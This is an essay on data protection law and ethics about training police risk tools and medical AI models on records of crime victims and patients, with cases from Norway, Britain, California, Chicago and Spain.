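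*Conceptualizing an AI-based Police Robot for Preventing Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2021), an article that introduced the idea, describes how PrevBOT would work. It would first flag chat rooms that contain sexualised language and have both children and adults present. It would then compare the writing of participants in those rooms with "linguistic fingerprints" from known offenders' past conversations. It would also estimate participants' age and gender from their writing, since people who groom children often lie about both.

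There is a good argument for training detectors on real chats. Much of the earlier research relied on conversations from Perverted-Justice, an American organisation, and none of them involved a real child. The article also describes an experiment in which software made no errors in distinguishing real children from adults posing as children. But the dataset was tiny, and all the impostors were police officers, who may have overused slang and misspellings. A detector trained on such chats might mostly learn how police officers think children write.

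Real logs record real abuse, and a single file can involve many victims. The article mentions a man sentenced in 2019 for abusing 270 children, mainly boys under 14. If the college used his chats, all 270 children would be data subjects in the training set, along with any identifiable friends or siblings they mentioned.

The project went through the regulatory sandbox of Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, which works through legal problems with developers there. *The Norwegian Police University College*, Datatilsynet's summary of the results, says that the project outlined how the college can legally do the research. The summary also considers it ethical, on a preliminary analysis, to begin research on data from criminal cases. Neither conclusion is binding or amounts to approval.

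The summary distinguishes lawful research from lawful use. A working PrevBOT would analyse the conversations of victims, offenders and people who are not suspected of anything, but the sandbox project focused on the research rather than on whether police may do this. Datatilsynet warns that approval for the research may be of little value if the finished tool is unlawful, and suggests planning early for a legal assessment of its use.

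If the police could never lawfully run PrevBOT, developing it would be wasted effort, and it would be hard to argue that training it on children's messages was necessary to prevent anything. The college could reply that nobody can assess how intrusive a tool is before it exists. That is a fair point about the first prototype, but a much weaker one once the prototype works and the developers ask for thousands more chats. It would make sense to begin with a few cases and require the legal assessment before adding more.

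Datatilsynet also worries that the tool's purpose may shift during development. The college says it wants to interrupt grooming, not to build cases against offenders, but there may be pressure to use the tool to collect evidence and pursue perpetrators. The authority thinks the project's intentions are so honourable that the ends may come to justify the means. It recommends that the college decide early which uses it would consider unethical and try to prevent them as it develops the tool.

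This worry is realistic because the original design already leans towards law enforcement. The 2021 article modelled PrevBOT on Sweetie 2.0, a computer-animated ten-year-old girl created to prevent webcam sex tourism. In ten weeks online, the researchers behind Sweetie identified a thousand potential offenders in 71 countries. They gave the file to Europol, the EU's police agency, and many arrests and convictions followed. That is law enforcement after the fact, though few people would object to the result. Software that can recognise a known offender by his linguistic fingerprint could likewise help prosecutors as well as prevent abuse. If the college expects such uses, it should include them in the stated purpose before it trains the model, and justify the use of the victims' messages for each of them.

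*AI-based Law Enforcement Online* (Sunde, 2022), an analysis of the draft AI Act, explains that the act adds requirements to those in data protection law but provides no legal basis for processing personal data. Sunde, a professor at the Police University College, does not oppose police AI. Her article argues that a blanket ban on predictive policing would be too sweeping, because officers have fewer ways to intervene online than on the street.

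### Is training police work?

The directive governs training if it counts as police work; otherwise, under Article 9, the GDPR applies. Norway's justice ministry had to take a position on this when it drafted a law on testing and developing police systems with real data. The resulting bill, Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet's *Endringer i politiregisterloven og grenseloven mv. (testing og utvikling av informasjonssystemer)* (2026), counts model training as "testing" and sets out the arguments on both sides.

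The ministry thinks the directive applies. It argues that police cannot fight crime with tools that nobody has adapted and tested, so developing the tools belongs to the same purpose as using them. It adds that Article 4(3) allows scientific use, which may include developing new methods. It also points to the AI Act's rule on using sensitive data to correct bias, which refers to the directive as well as the GDPR. The ministry argues that mentioning the directive there would be pointless if only the GDPR could govern the training of police systems.

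The data protection authority and the Norwegian digitalisation agency disagree with the ministry. They read the purposes in Article 1(1) as traditional police tasks, and note that the Court of Justice interprets exceptions to the GDPR strictly. The digitalisation agency considers it clear that training a machine is a different purpose from the one for which police collected the data. It warns that the directive would cover processing that belongs under the GDPR if every project with an indirect benefit for crime prevention counted as prevention. It also notes that the sandbox report on PrevBOT reached the opposite conclusion from the ministry's. The data protection authority is slightly less categorical, and accepts that recital 27 and some scholarship support treating certain research as "prevention".

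The regulators probably have the better argument on the text. The Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet concedes that the wording of Article 1(1) is aimed at traditional police tasks and not directly at technology. Its claim that development shares the purpose of crime-fighting is also hard to reconcile with the Bulgarian judgment, which split crime-fighting into several purposes. A transcription tool might serve all of them, making it unclear which one its training belongs to.

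The ministry is on firmer ground when it talks about practice. Developers may take data for several projects from the same police register, and it would be confusing if the rules changed from one project to the next. The two regimes would differ mainly as follows, with the last two rows reflecting the ministry's account of Norwegian law:

| | Directive governs training | GDPR governs training |
|---|---|---|
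| Reusing evidence | A law, necessity and proportionality | A law that permits leaving the directive, a legal basis, and an Article 9 exception for health data |
| Someone asks to see her data | Police can refuse without revealing whether they hold any | Police must cite the exemption they rely on, which may reveal that they do |
| Telling people about the training | Regulations to provide safeguards | Duty limited where a law regulates the new use |

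The ministry is particularly concerned about access requests. If people could learn from a refusal that the police had a file on them, officers would have to check every item before using it for training, and the dataset might end up less representative. The concern makes sense for a suspect who does not know that the police are interested in him, but it makes little sense for Ruth, who gave the police her statement and knows they have it. Since controllers already have to distinguish victims from suspects, they could presumably tell victims more.

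Norway's neighbours have mostly avoided the question. According to the bill, Denmark relies on general police powers. In Sweden, agencies are usually assumed to need no separate legal basis for tests their ordinary work requires, and an official inquiry into the Security Service's data took the same view of IT development. Finnish law allows police to use their registers for "development" without specifying what kind. The European Commission could address the issue in its current evaluation of the directive. EDRi's *Shadow Evaluation Report* (2026), a study of how five member states have implemented the directive, is meant to influence that evaluation.

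### What the Norwegian parliament passed

The parliament adopted the bill at its first reading on 9 June 2026. Stortinget's *Lovvedtak 80* (2026) adds one sentence to the scope of the Police Databases Act, so that the act also applies when police process data to test and develop systems for use within its scope. The government decides when the law takes effect and may issue detailed regulations.

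That sentence may not end the legal dispute. The ministry acknowledges that the GDPR is part of the European Economic Area agreement, which binds Norway, while the directive is not. Statutes that fulfil Norway's obligations under the agreement prevail over conflicting ones. If the Court of Justice holds that the GDPR governs the training of police models, the new sentence could lose much of its effect.

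Most of the protection for victims will come from the regulations. The ministry's police department proposed some of them in a consultation paper, Politiavdelingen's *Høring* (2024). Police could use real data only if achieving the purpose with anonymous or fictitious data were impossible or disproportionately difficult. The controller would have to approve the use, and police would have to consult the data protection authority beforehand in more cases than they do now.

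These are sensible rules, but it is odd that parliament did not put the main one in the statute, since it did so for border control. The same law lets officials use travellers' data for development only if anonymous or fictitious data will not do, and for no longer than necessary. The safeguard for criminal evidence, such as a rape victim's statement, is in regulations that a government can change without asking parliament.

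The law also covers recordings from phone tapping, bugging and the covert reading of devices. The ministry originally proposed this "with some doubt", because these methods are so intrusive. It concluded that police need tools to transcribe, translate and summarise large amounts of intercepted material, and that an off-the-shelf program may not understand a criminal group's slang. Police would have to show that less intrusive data are insufficient. They must also delete a suspect's calls with close relations, or with people bound by professional secrecy, unless the other person is a suspect too. Those deleted calls should therefore never reach a training set. The deletion rule does not cover what the security service intercepts in its preventive work.

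A committee that oversees covert surveillance asked for the power to check every stage, from collecting the data to using the finished model. The ministry replied that the committee's role is to check afterwards whether police have used the material lawfully, though it expects police to document their plans well enough for the committee to do so.

The data protection authority supported legislation but had reservations. It noted that people do not give this information to the police freely and may never find out about the new use. It also objected that police could develop tools that no law allows them to use, the same problem that PrevBOT raised. The ministry saw no difficulty, reasoning that using a system affects people far more than developing it does. That is true of a person whom the police flag by mistake, but less obviously true of a victim whose statement goes into the training set,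 because the intrusion on her happens during development.

Victims had little part in this debate. The ministry invited comments from DIXI, a resource centre for rape victims, and from the Norwegian branch of Save the Children, but neither is on its list of respondents. Apart from the bar association, all the respondents listed are public bodies.

In its comments, the Police University College asked for an explicit right to share police data with research institutions that have the technical skills for projects like PrevBOT. The ministry declined, saying that it had not studied or consulted on wider sharing and that the existing provision on disclosure for research was flexible enough. Police may hire consultants or a software company to work on their behalf, provided the company handles the data only as the police instruct. A university that wants the chat logs for its own research still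 needs permission under the research provision.

### How much of the case file?

Police files contain a lot that no court ever looks at. If officers copied Ruth's phone to recover her partner's threats, they would also copy her messages to her sister, her photographs and her searches for a new flat. The Court of Justice accepts that investigators must collect data before they know what is relevant, but that reasoning does not justify training a model on the data that turns out to be irrelevant. Data minimisation therefore has to start with the investigation, because data that officers never copy cannot end up in a training set.

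A strict rule for the next stage would allow training only on material that someone examined as evidence in the original case. It would exclude most of the data on Ruth's phone, and a regulator could check compliance against the court record. PrevBOT's plan is somewhat similar, because the college would take its chats from cases in which a court found that grooming had occurred.

Evidence examined in court doesn't come from typical cases. Police and prosecutors drop many complaints, sometimes because the victim was drunk or could not face a trial, and a model trained without those complaints might fail to recognise similar ones. A classifier also needs harmless examples, and courts seldom have reason to examine harmless conversations. These limitations are real, but they don't justify training on the entire contents of phones. Developers could start with the examined evidence and explain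 why they need each further type of record.

The records they need depend on the tool. In Britain, the ICO has published a sandbox report on West Yorkshire Police's Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool, which uses supervised machine learning (training on labelled examples) to support risk assessments after domestic abuse incidents. Ruth's statement would be an obvious training example for such a tool. Her account of being grabbed by the throat, and of any earlier threats, is plainly relevant to risk. Developers could remove irrelevant details, such as her new address and her sister's name, before anyone labels the text.

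Police also have to avoid keeping victims' records just because researchers might want them. Before the directive existed, the Swedish data protection authority (Datainspektionen, 2015) examined folders in which the Stockholm police had recorded information about victims, including women at risk. The police wanted to use the information to assess threats against the victims and to supply ongoing research. The authority required them to separate the data physically from operational police work and to restrict access to what was absolutely necessary. After that, it permitted only uses connected with the registered people's rights and with legal responsibility for the records.

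The decision did not simply order the police to destroy everything, presumably because the people in the folders might have needed the contents to bring a claim. The same solution could work for a training set that turns out to be unlawful. Developers would lose access immediately, but victims could still find out what the set contained.

### Courts and their judgments

Courts also hold evidence, and they write judgments that retell it. The Court of Justice judgment suggests that when a criminal court trains software on its own files, the software's purpose determines which law applies, even though the controller is a criminal justice body. A tool that helps judges find relevant passages in the evidence for a trial arguably falls under the directive. Software that removes names from judgments before publication serves public access to case law more than prosecution, so the GDPR fits more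 naturally. The court could probably rely on its public task as the legal basis for training such software, and Ruth might well welcome it.

Companies are interested in judgments too, because they are well written, detailed and often free. In December 2024 Norway's data protection authority published its sandbox report on LawAi, a legal AI tool made by Juridisk ABC. According to DataGuidance's *Norway*, the project examined which legal bases the company could rely on. A private developer has to consider its legal basis even when the judgments are public.

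A developer would probably claim a legitimate interest under Article 6 of the GDPR to train on the judgment in Ruth's case, but Articles 9 and 10 could still prevent it. Article 10 allows the processing of data on criminal convictions and offences only under official control or under a law with appropriate safeguards. This mainly protects her partner. Ruth has to rely on Article 9, which covers health data, because the judgment describes her injuries. Article 9 makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the court published the judgment, not Ruth. Unless national law offers another exception, the developer should remove the passages about her injuries or leave the judgment out.

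## Can a victim's record end up being used to judge the victim?

It can. In 2021, San Francisco police used an ordinary database search, without AI, to link a woman to a property crime through DNA she had given years earlier as a sexual assault victim.

Risk models can use a victim's record in two ways. Police might use Ruth's history as a victim to calculate her own risk score. Or developers might include her history among thousands of training examples that teach a model how much risk to assign to people with similar histories. Ruth suffers the consequences of a bad score about herself, but when her record is only a training example, the consequences fall mostly on other people.

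### DNA from a rape examination

After a sexual assault, a laboratory needs the victim's DNA to tell it apart from the attacker's. San Francisco's police laboratory kept victims' profiles in a local database and searched them when it had DNA from other crimes. In February 2022, Chesa Boudin, then the district attorney, disclosed that one of these searches had linked a victim to another crime, and he dropped the case against the victim. Federal law kept victims' profiles out of the national DNA database, but it did not stop a city from searching its own database.

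California closed that gap the same year with a statute, SB 1228. Police may now use a victim's DNA only for purposes directly related to the incident they are investigating. They may not compare it with DNA from unrelated cases, or put it in a database that would allow the comparison.

This is a much firmer purpose limit than the tests of necessity and proportionality in the Bulgarian case, because California's legislators did the weighing themselves. A detective cannot argue that a particular burglary is serious enough to justify using a victim's profile. The drawback is that police may miss a murderer whose profile they hold only because she was once raped. The rule also covers only DNA, so it would not stop anyone from training a model on a victim's statement.

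### The homicide prediction project

In April 2025 the British charity Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice data project. Statewatch's *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system* describes an attempt to identify characteristics that predict that someone will kill. The ministry signed a data-sharing agreement with Greater Manchester Police in May 2023. According to Statewatch, the force shared data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people.

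The Guardian's *UK creating 'murder prediction' tool to identify people most likely to kill* (2025) reports that the types of data to be shared under the agreement include the age at which a person first appeared as a victim, including of domestic violence. The agreement also lists "health markers" for mental illness, addiction, self-harm, suicide, vulnerability and disability.

Statewatch concluded that the project used data about people with no convictions, some of whom had simply gone to the police for help. Officials strongly denied this. The Ministry of Justice had given much the same account 17 months earlier in *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023), a reply to questions about the project. It said the project included only people who had at least one conviction before 2015 and a full probation risk assessment, and that it acquired police data only for them.

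The ministry is probably right about who was in the dataset. A list of data types shows what police could share about each person, but not whose data they shared. The final report, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025), describes a national group of 274,811 people, all with convictions. The two forces that took part, Greater Manchester and West Midlands, supplied data on only about 23,000 of them (about 8%). Statewatch's range would fit the national group much better than it would fit one force's data.

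But the denial doesn't address the other half of the complaint. Many people with convictions are also victims. Suppose Ruth had a conviction for shoplifting and a probation assessment from 2012, and an earlier partner had beaten her. She would belong to the group, and the agreement would cover the age at which she first reported violence. The police would have recorded her age because she needed protection, while the ministry would have wanted to know whether that fact made her more likely to kill someone.

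The ministry paid little attention to this in its paperwork. Its *Full Risk Assessment* includes a question about whether the project clearly distinguishes suspects, convicted people, victims and witnesses, but nobody ticked an answer. However, the question is in a part of the form meant only for operational data, and the ministry regarded the project as research. As in the Norwegian dispute about police systems, the safeguards that apply depend on how the project is classified.

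The ministry also rated the chance that the public would disagree with the project's aim at one out of five, the lowest score. It noted that the Prime Minister's office had commissioned the work and that police and probation staff had helped to define its aims, but this shows only that the government approved. Europol's *Assessing Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025), an ethics method for police, has a better test, which is whether the public would accept the technology if its use became generally known. When Statewatch's researcher asked about the project again in September 2024, in another *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2024), the ministry refused to repeat its answers and said only that it had carried out no internal reviews.

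### What the ministry's model learned

In a study published in December 2025, Setchi and colleagues used over 1,500 variables describing each person's life before 2015 to train models to predict who would be convicted of serious violence in the following nine years. About 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women were convicted.

Their preferred model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate contribution from each factor, measured in log-odds. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose such a model learned to add 0.5 (an invented number) for anyone who had been a victim before the age of 18. That would raise a woman's predicted risk from the average of 1.9% to about 3.1%. Ruth's record would have helped to set that 0.5, but the group contained some 25,000 other women, so removing her record would hardly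 change the number, and every woman with a similar childhood would still get the higher score.

The model performed about as well as one would expect for such a rare outcome. In data not used to train it, 18% of the men it flagged were later convicted of serious violence, as were 4.5% of the women it flagged. The figure for women is unreliable because the test included few women. If the ministry used the same threshold on real cases, most of the people flagged would not be convicted of serious violence within nine years. Setchi and colleagues point out that the highest-risk people already get more supervision, which may have prevented some offences.

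The sensitive data contributed little. The agreement had described the health markers as "expected to have significant predictive power". No health variable made the top 100 for men, although psychological problems, including depression, ranked eighth for women. Adding the police data to the existing model did not improve it. Better records might have done more, since much of the health information was self-reported and the police data covered few people. The ministry can also fairly reply that it could not have known this without testing. That is an argument for one study, but data minimisation should make it harder for the next team to collect the same markers based on the same expectation.

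Setchi and colleagues list the 20 most useful police variables. None is explicitly about the person's own experience as a victim, and they don't report whether they tested one that was. The top variable is whether someone has "been involved in an incident" outside their probation area, and another is years since their last contact with police. Neither description distinguishes the person who called for help from the person who hit her. If these variables include victims' calls, Ruth's reports could affect her score even in a model with no field for victims.

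Callouts to domestic incidents pose the same problem. Police record them by address, so a history of violence at Ruth's flat could count against her as well as her partner. The team excluded callouts for ethical reasons and because it lacked resources, but suggested that future research look at their value.

The ministry maintains that the project was research and affected nobody's case. Its risk assessment rated "function creep", the gradual spread of data to new uses, as very unlikely, because staff would delete the police data at the end and any further analysis would need a new assessment. The final report nonetheless encourages police forces to develop their own predictors for people with convictions, and proposes letting forces keep anonymised data for research after the usual deletion date. Neither proposal breaks the promise to delete the project's data, but research findings and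 trained models can spread to new uses even after that data is deleted.

Ministry staff already score people with an older system, OASys. They completed 9,420 assessments in one week, according to Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, and prisoners complained that they could not correct false information in OASys. The government planned to replace the system in 2026 and is also considering predictive analytics for children. When a member of parliament asked which health data about children would go to schools and police, Richards (2026) replied for the ministry in *Crime Prevention* that an advisory panel was still being set up and had recommended no data sources.

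### When the victim is supposed to benefit

There is a serious argument for using records of victimisation, because people who have been shot or beaten are more likely than others to be attacked again, and a model that leaves this out will miss some of the people who most need help. JUSTICE, a British law reform charity, describes one such use in *Pioneering data project to examine whether health data could guide earlier support*. It wants to know whether GP records stripped of direct identifiers could reveal domestic abuse survivors' unmet need for legal help.

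Chicago's police department kept a Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as either the shooter or the victim. Later versions counted the times someone had been the victim of a shooting or serious assault, alongside factors such as age and arrests. Being shot raised a person's score, which made sense for predicting who might be shot next, but officers saw a single score that didn't separate the risk of being shot from the risk of shooting someone.

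Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, evaluated a 2013 pilot with 426 people on the list. They found that people on the list were no less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a homicide or shooting, but were more likely to be arrested for one. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to find suspects. The evaluation shows how police used the list, but it can't show the effect of the victimisation data added later, because the pilot version relied on people's links to homicide victims rather than on their own injuries. The department stopped using the scores in late 2019.

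Spain's VioGén system has a clearer purpose. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer fills in a questionnaire about the assault, the man and her own circumstances. A formula estimates the risk that he will attack her again, and officers can raise the estimated risk level if they think it is too low. The police then match their protection to that level. The woman's illness, addiction or suicidal thoughts can count as signs that she is vulnerable, whereas the British project collected similar markers to see whether they indicated that someone was dangerous.

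Police still use VioGén to judge the victim in one sense, because a low score can mean less protection. The New York Times reported in 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of them at negligible or low risk. That is alarming, but 55 of 98 isn't an error rate, because it leaves out the women whom police protected successfully and the many low-risk women who weren't attacked again. To find out whether VioGén saves lives, researchers would need to compare similar women whose cases the police handled with and without it.

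The purpose set for a score about a named victim should therefore cover what happens after the forecast. A sensible rule might allow Ruth's history as a victim to be used in deciding whether to offer her protection, but never in deciding her sentence, her supervision or whether to investigate her. This rule would be hard to enforce where one visit serves both purposes. In Chicago, for example, officers offered social services and warned about arrest on the same visit.

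The rule would need an extra condition for training, because Ruth's record might affect someone else's score. Even with her name removed from the dataset, the model could still treat a teenager's report of abuse as a reason for suspicion. Developers should check what the model has learned about victims as a group, and keep that out of any score that can be used against them.

### Does this stop people from reporting?

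Campaigners in San Francisco argued, plausibly, that some women will refuse a rape examination if it can lead to their arrest years later. Those most likely to refuse have reason to fear the police, such as sex workers, drug users and people with convictions, and they are often at high risk of violence.

The best British evidence that people respond to what may happen to their data comes from immigration. In 2020, three police oversight and standards bodies reported on how forces shared victims' details with the Home Office. They found that fear of deportation deterred migrants from reporting crime, and recommended that police stop sharing domestic abuse victims' details with immigration enforcement. But deportation is a severe and easily understood threat to a particular person. It doesn't follow that someone will hesitate to call the police because her record might become one of 274,811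 in a dataset.

The idea that risk models deter victims from reporting is mostly an assumption. No study appears to have measured whether reports fell after the disclosures in San Francisco or Manchester. The homicide project cannot have deterred many people before April 2025, because hardly anyone knew about it. Afterwards, a victim might reasonably have taken The Guardian's headline to mean that reporting her partner would put her on a list of potential murderers, unless she had heard and believed the ministry's denial.

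Researchers could test this by comparing reports of domestic abuse in Greater Manchester, before and after the disclosure, with reports in police forces that the news did not mention. The comparison would be imperfect because the story was national and reporting rates change for many other reasons. A survey would be easier, but people are not very good at predicting whether they would call the police if they were in danger at home.

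Until someone does this work, deterrence is a good reason for caution but a weak basis for claims about how many victims will stay silent. The case for a purpose limit doesn't depend on deterrence, because even if every victim kept reporting, Ruth would have a fair complaint if the police used her call for help as evidence that she was dangerous.

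## May medical records train models beyond the patient's own care?

Hospitals and health services may often let developers train models on patients' records without asking the patients. English, European and American law all allow this, though on very different conditions. Two well-known British projects got into trouble because the organisations in charge did not meet conditions they could have met without much difficulty.

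### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, an AI company that Google had bought the year before. DeepMind was building Streams, an app that alerts doctors when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, which can kill patients if nobody notices it in time. New Scientist reported in 2016 that the records went back five years and included HIV infections, drug overdoses and abortions.

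Streams did not learn from any of this. It applied a fixed NHS formula to blood results, and DeepMind used the records to test the app rather than to train a model. But testing raised the same legal question as training would have, namely whether building a tool with everyone's records is part of looking after them. The Royal Free argued that it was "direct care", for which British doctors rely on implied consent. (Nobody signs a form before a hospital sends her blood to its laboratory.)

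The ICO disagreed, finding in July 2017 that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998 because it had not told patients enough and had not shown that testing an app required 1.6 million records. One of the regulator's examples was a patient much like Ruth, who had come to the emergency department in the previous five years and would not expect a company to be testing a phone app with her file.

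The ICO made the Royal Free sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit. It did not fine anyone, and the hospital went on using Streams.

### Why the patients could not sue together

Andrew Prismall, one of the patients, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million. An earlier version of the claim relied on data protection law, but in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the UK Supreme Court rejected a similar claim for millions of iPhone users because nobody had proved that each user suffered damage. Prismall therefore claimed for misuse of private information, a wrong developed by the courts. It allows people to recover damages for losing control of information they reasonably expected to stay private.

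He brought a representative action, in which one person sues for a whole class without its members signing up. All the members must have the same interest in the claim. To avoid going through 1.6 million files, his lawyers sought the same sum for every patient, based on what all the cases had in common.

This approach defeated the claim. Some patients had been to hospital once for something minor, and their records showed little more than the visit. Others might have made their treatment public themselves. The High Court held in May 2023 that the least affected patient had no realistic prospect of winning more than trivial damages, if she had a claim at all, so neither did the class. The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. A woman whose file recorded an abortion would have had a much stronger case, but under this approach the court had to disregard the abortion because most patients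 had not had one.

Neither court found the transfer lawful. Patients can still sue individually, and in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025) the Court of Appeal held that a data protection claim for distress does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. But suing Google makes little financial sense when the damages might not cover a day of a barrister's time. Lawyers could sign up patients one by one, but a woman who joins a claim about leaked abortion records has to tell somebody about the abortion. In the EU, approved organisations can seek compensation for groups of people under Directive 2020/1828, whereas the British government decided in 2021 not to let charities bring data protection claims for people who had not asked them to. English patients therefore mostly depend on the regulator.

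### Foresight and the Covid records

In the second British project, researchers at University College London and King's College London did train a model, Foresight, on the records of about 57 million people in England. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) explains that the researchers wanted to predict events such as heart attacks and hospital admissions so that the NHS could intervene earlier.

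NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* compares the model to auto-complete. A program lists each patient's medical events in order, and the model learns to predict the next one. Ruth's sequence might be wrist fracture, X-ray, painkillers, depression, antidepressants. The training data contained over 10 billion events of more than 40,000 types, dated between November 2018 and December 2023. Researchers worked with the data inside NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a computer system that lets them take out only results that staff have checked.

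The national model used coded data, which one of its lead researchers called "broad but shallow". The team hoped to add clinicians' notes, blood tests and scans later. *Foresight* (2022) describes an earlier model that had already used the free text of hospital records, including mental health records. Free text matters for Ruth because her doctor's note records who broke her wrist, which the code for the injury does not show.

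Data minimisation raises the question of why the researchers needed everyone's records. They reasonably answered that minority groups and people with rare diseases tend to be missing from smaller datasets, so a model trained on everyone may serve them better. It would still be useful to know how much worse a model trained on five million people would be.

The dispute was about coded records that the NHS had collected from general practitioners (GPs) during the pandemic, under a legal direction that covered only Covid-19 purposes. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that anyone was using these records to train Foresight. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that the committee asked NHS England to stop the processing and refer itself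 to the ICO. GPs are controllers of their patients' records, and the college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said in an RCGP statement (2025) that they wanted to be sure nobody was using the data "beyond its scope".

NHS England paused the project in early June 2025 while its data protection officer reviewed it. It told Pulse that it had discussed the project's "strict governance and controls" with the doctors (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

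It is unclear whether Foresight was Covid research. The King's announcement says that the model was restricted to Covid research but that the researchers were exploring how to widen its scope. NHS England's case study describes predicting health outcomes "following the COVID-19 pandemic". If "following" only means "after", the phrase covers every illness in England since 2020 and sets no limit. It could also reasonably be read more narrowly, as research into how infection and vaccination changed people's later risk of conditions such as heart attacks. But that research does not obviously need a model that can predict 40,000 kinds of event.

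NHS England held the GP records under a direction for Covid-19 purposes. If that direction did not cover the project, the research exemption does not make the project lawful, because a presumption that research is a compatible purpose does not extend a legal power.

### Who approved Foresight?

NHS England pointed out that the GP profession's advisory group had reviewed the data sharing agreement behind Foresight. According to a health minister's written answer in Parliament, *NHS* (Merron, 2025), the group gave its advice in June 2020 and July 2021, and a separate NHS panel reviewed the agreement eight times between June 2020 and November 2022. These reviews are not very reassuring, because they took place before Foresight began in 2023 and considered an umbrella agreement for research on heart disease and Covid-19, not a plan to train a generative model on the whole population.

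A board run by the research programme approved individual projects under that agreement. An NHS representative sat on the board and had to consent to each project, so NHS England can't claim that researchers acted without its knowledge. *Medical Records* (Merron, 2025), a second answer given ten days later, adds that the agreement predates NHS England's current Advisory Group for Data. This explains why the original agreement never went to that group, but not why nobody consulted the group about Foresight.

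The fullest case against the project is *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint dated 6 July from medConfidential, a group that campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records. The complaint is hostile and compares the project's leaders to people who profited from pandemic contracts. It argues that Health Data Research UK, the charity leading the programme, made decisions that belonged to NHS England, and that extending a Covid-only approval from 2020 to cover an AI model from 2023 broke purpose limitation. It also reports that in June 2025 NHS England ended the programme's power to approve its own projects. The Advisory Group for Data then reviewed the projects waiting to start and did not support most of them.

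medConfidential accepts that researchers could have carried out Foresight safely under the agreed procedures, and that the finished model was still locked inside NHS England's system. That strengthens the case for proper review, because the project might well have passed.

The ICO does not appear to have published a decision on Foresight, although the dispute concerns nearly everyone's medical history, so its findings are hard to establish. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a later attack on some of the same people, says the ICO found that NHS England was the controller and Health Data Research UK was not. It also says the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project but found that it had not followed NHS England's rules. When someone requested the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO (2025) withheld part of it. The Advisory Group for Data's *AGD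 minutes* (2025) for 7 August list an update on Foresight in a confidential session.

The project remained paused in 2026. According to a preprint the researchers published in August, quoted by medConfidential, they had trained several versions of the model before they lost access, including one on the full training set. They had begun to evaluate its predictions but had not asked to take any results out. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) says that nobody has since submitted the project for approval. The pause prevents new uses of the records but does not undo the training. medConfidential complains that the project never assessed how to prove that the model contained no memorised personal data.

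Meanwhile, the government found a more orthodox way to reuse the same GP records. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* explains that a direction issued in February 2026 requires NHS England to share them for wider health research if certain conditions are met. One condition in NHS England's transparency notice (2026) is explicit consent, given by the patient or on the patient's behalf. NHS England's *GP Data for Consented Research service* calls this "a new purpose". Doctors' representatives had worried that repurposing the data could damage trust, according to Digital Health News' *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* (2025). But a separate legal instrument and a consent condition make the new purpose much easier to defend than stretching the old one would be. The direction would not authorise another Foresight, since most of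 the 57 million people never agreed to join a study.

Patients who object to these uses can register a National Data Opt-out, and over three million have done so. The National Data Guardian's *Annual report 2024-25* (2025) warns that the opt-out no longer works as many people believe, because planning and operational work are exempt. Pandemic research was also exempt. According to medConfidential, the GP dataset excluded people who had told their own practice not to share their data, but NHS England did not apply the national opt-out.

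### Does the law still apply once the names are gone?

When King's announced Foresight, it said that "personal information has been stripped away", and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the data "anonymised". If he was right, purpose limitation did not apply to the training, and much of the argument about Covid was irrelevant.

The complaint gives good reason to think he was wrong. NHS England replaced names, addresses, NHS numbers and dates of birth with a code, but kept the dates of medical events. A woman who has given birth three times has three dates in her record, and medConfidential says the combination is almost certainly unique. Anyone who recognises her by those dates can read everything else filed under the same code.

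A rough calculation supports this. England has about 600,000 births a year, so about 1,600 women gave birth on the day the mother in this example had her first child. Suppose, generously, that they all had two more children, and that each later birth could fall on any of 1,000 days. Only one or two of those women would share her second date, and the chance that one of them also shared her third would be about 1 in 600. Her family and a violent former husband would know all three dates.

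He would need access to the data, and NHS England admits only approved researchers, so the practical risk is low. The data is still not anonymous, however, and researchers who study this problem doubt that deleting more fields would solve it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute called de-identifying such rich records "notoriously challenging" and wanted the models kept under strict NHS control.

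The leading European judgment on coded data is *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular in Spain for comments. It replaced the commenters' names with codes, kept the key, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Five people complained that the agency had never told them Deloitte would be a recipient. The agency replied that Deloitte had received no personal data because it could not tell who had written what.

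The Court of Justice accepted in 2025 that coded data need not be personal data for every recipient. But a controller's duty to tell people who will receive their data arises when it collects the data, and depends on whether the controller can identify them at that time. The agency could identify the people whose coded comments it sent to Deloitte, so it should have told them about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them.

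This reasoning would help Foresight's researchers more than it would help NHS England. NHS England can link the codes back to patients, so the records are personal data in its hands, and it has to justify making them available. Whether they are also personal data for the researchers depends on whether the researchers could realistically identify patients. The contracts and the monitored environment make that harder, but the dates recorded for birth events make it easier.

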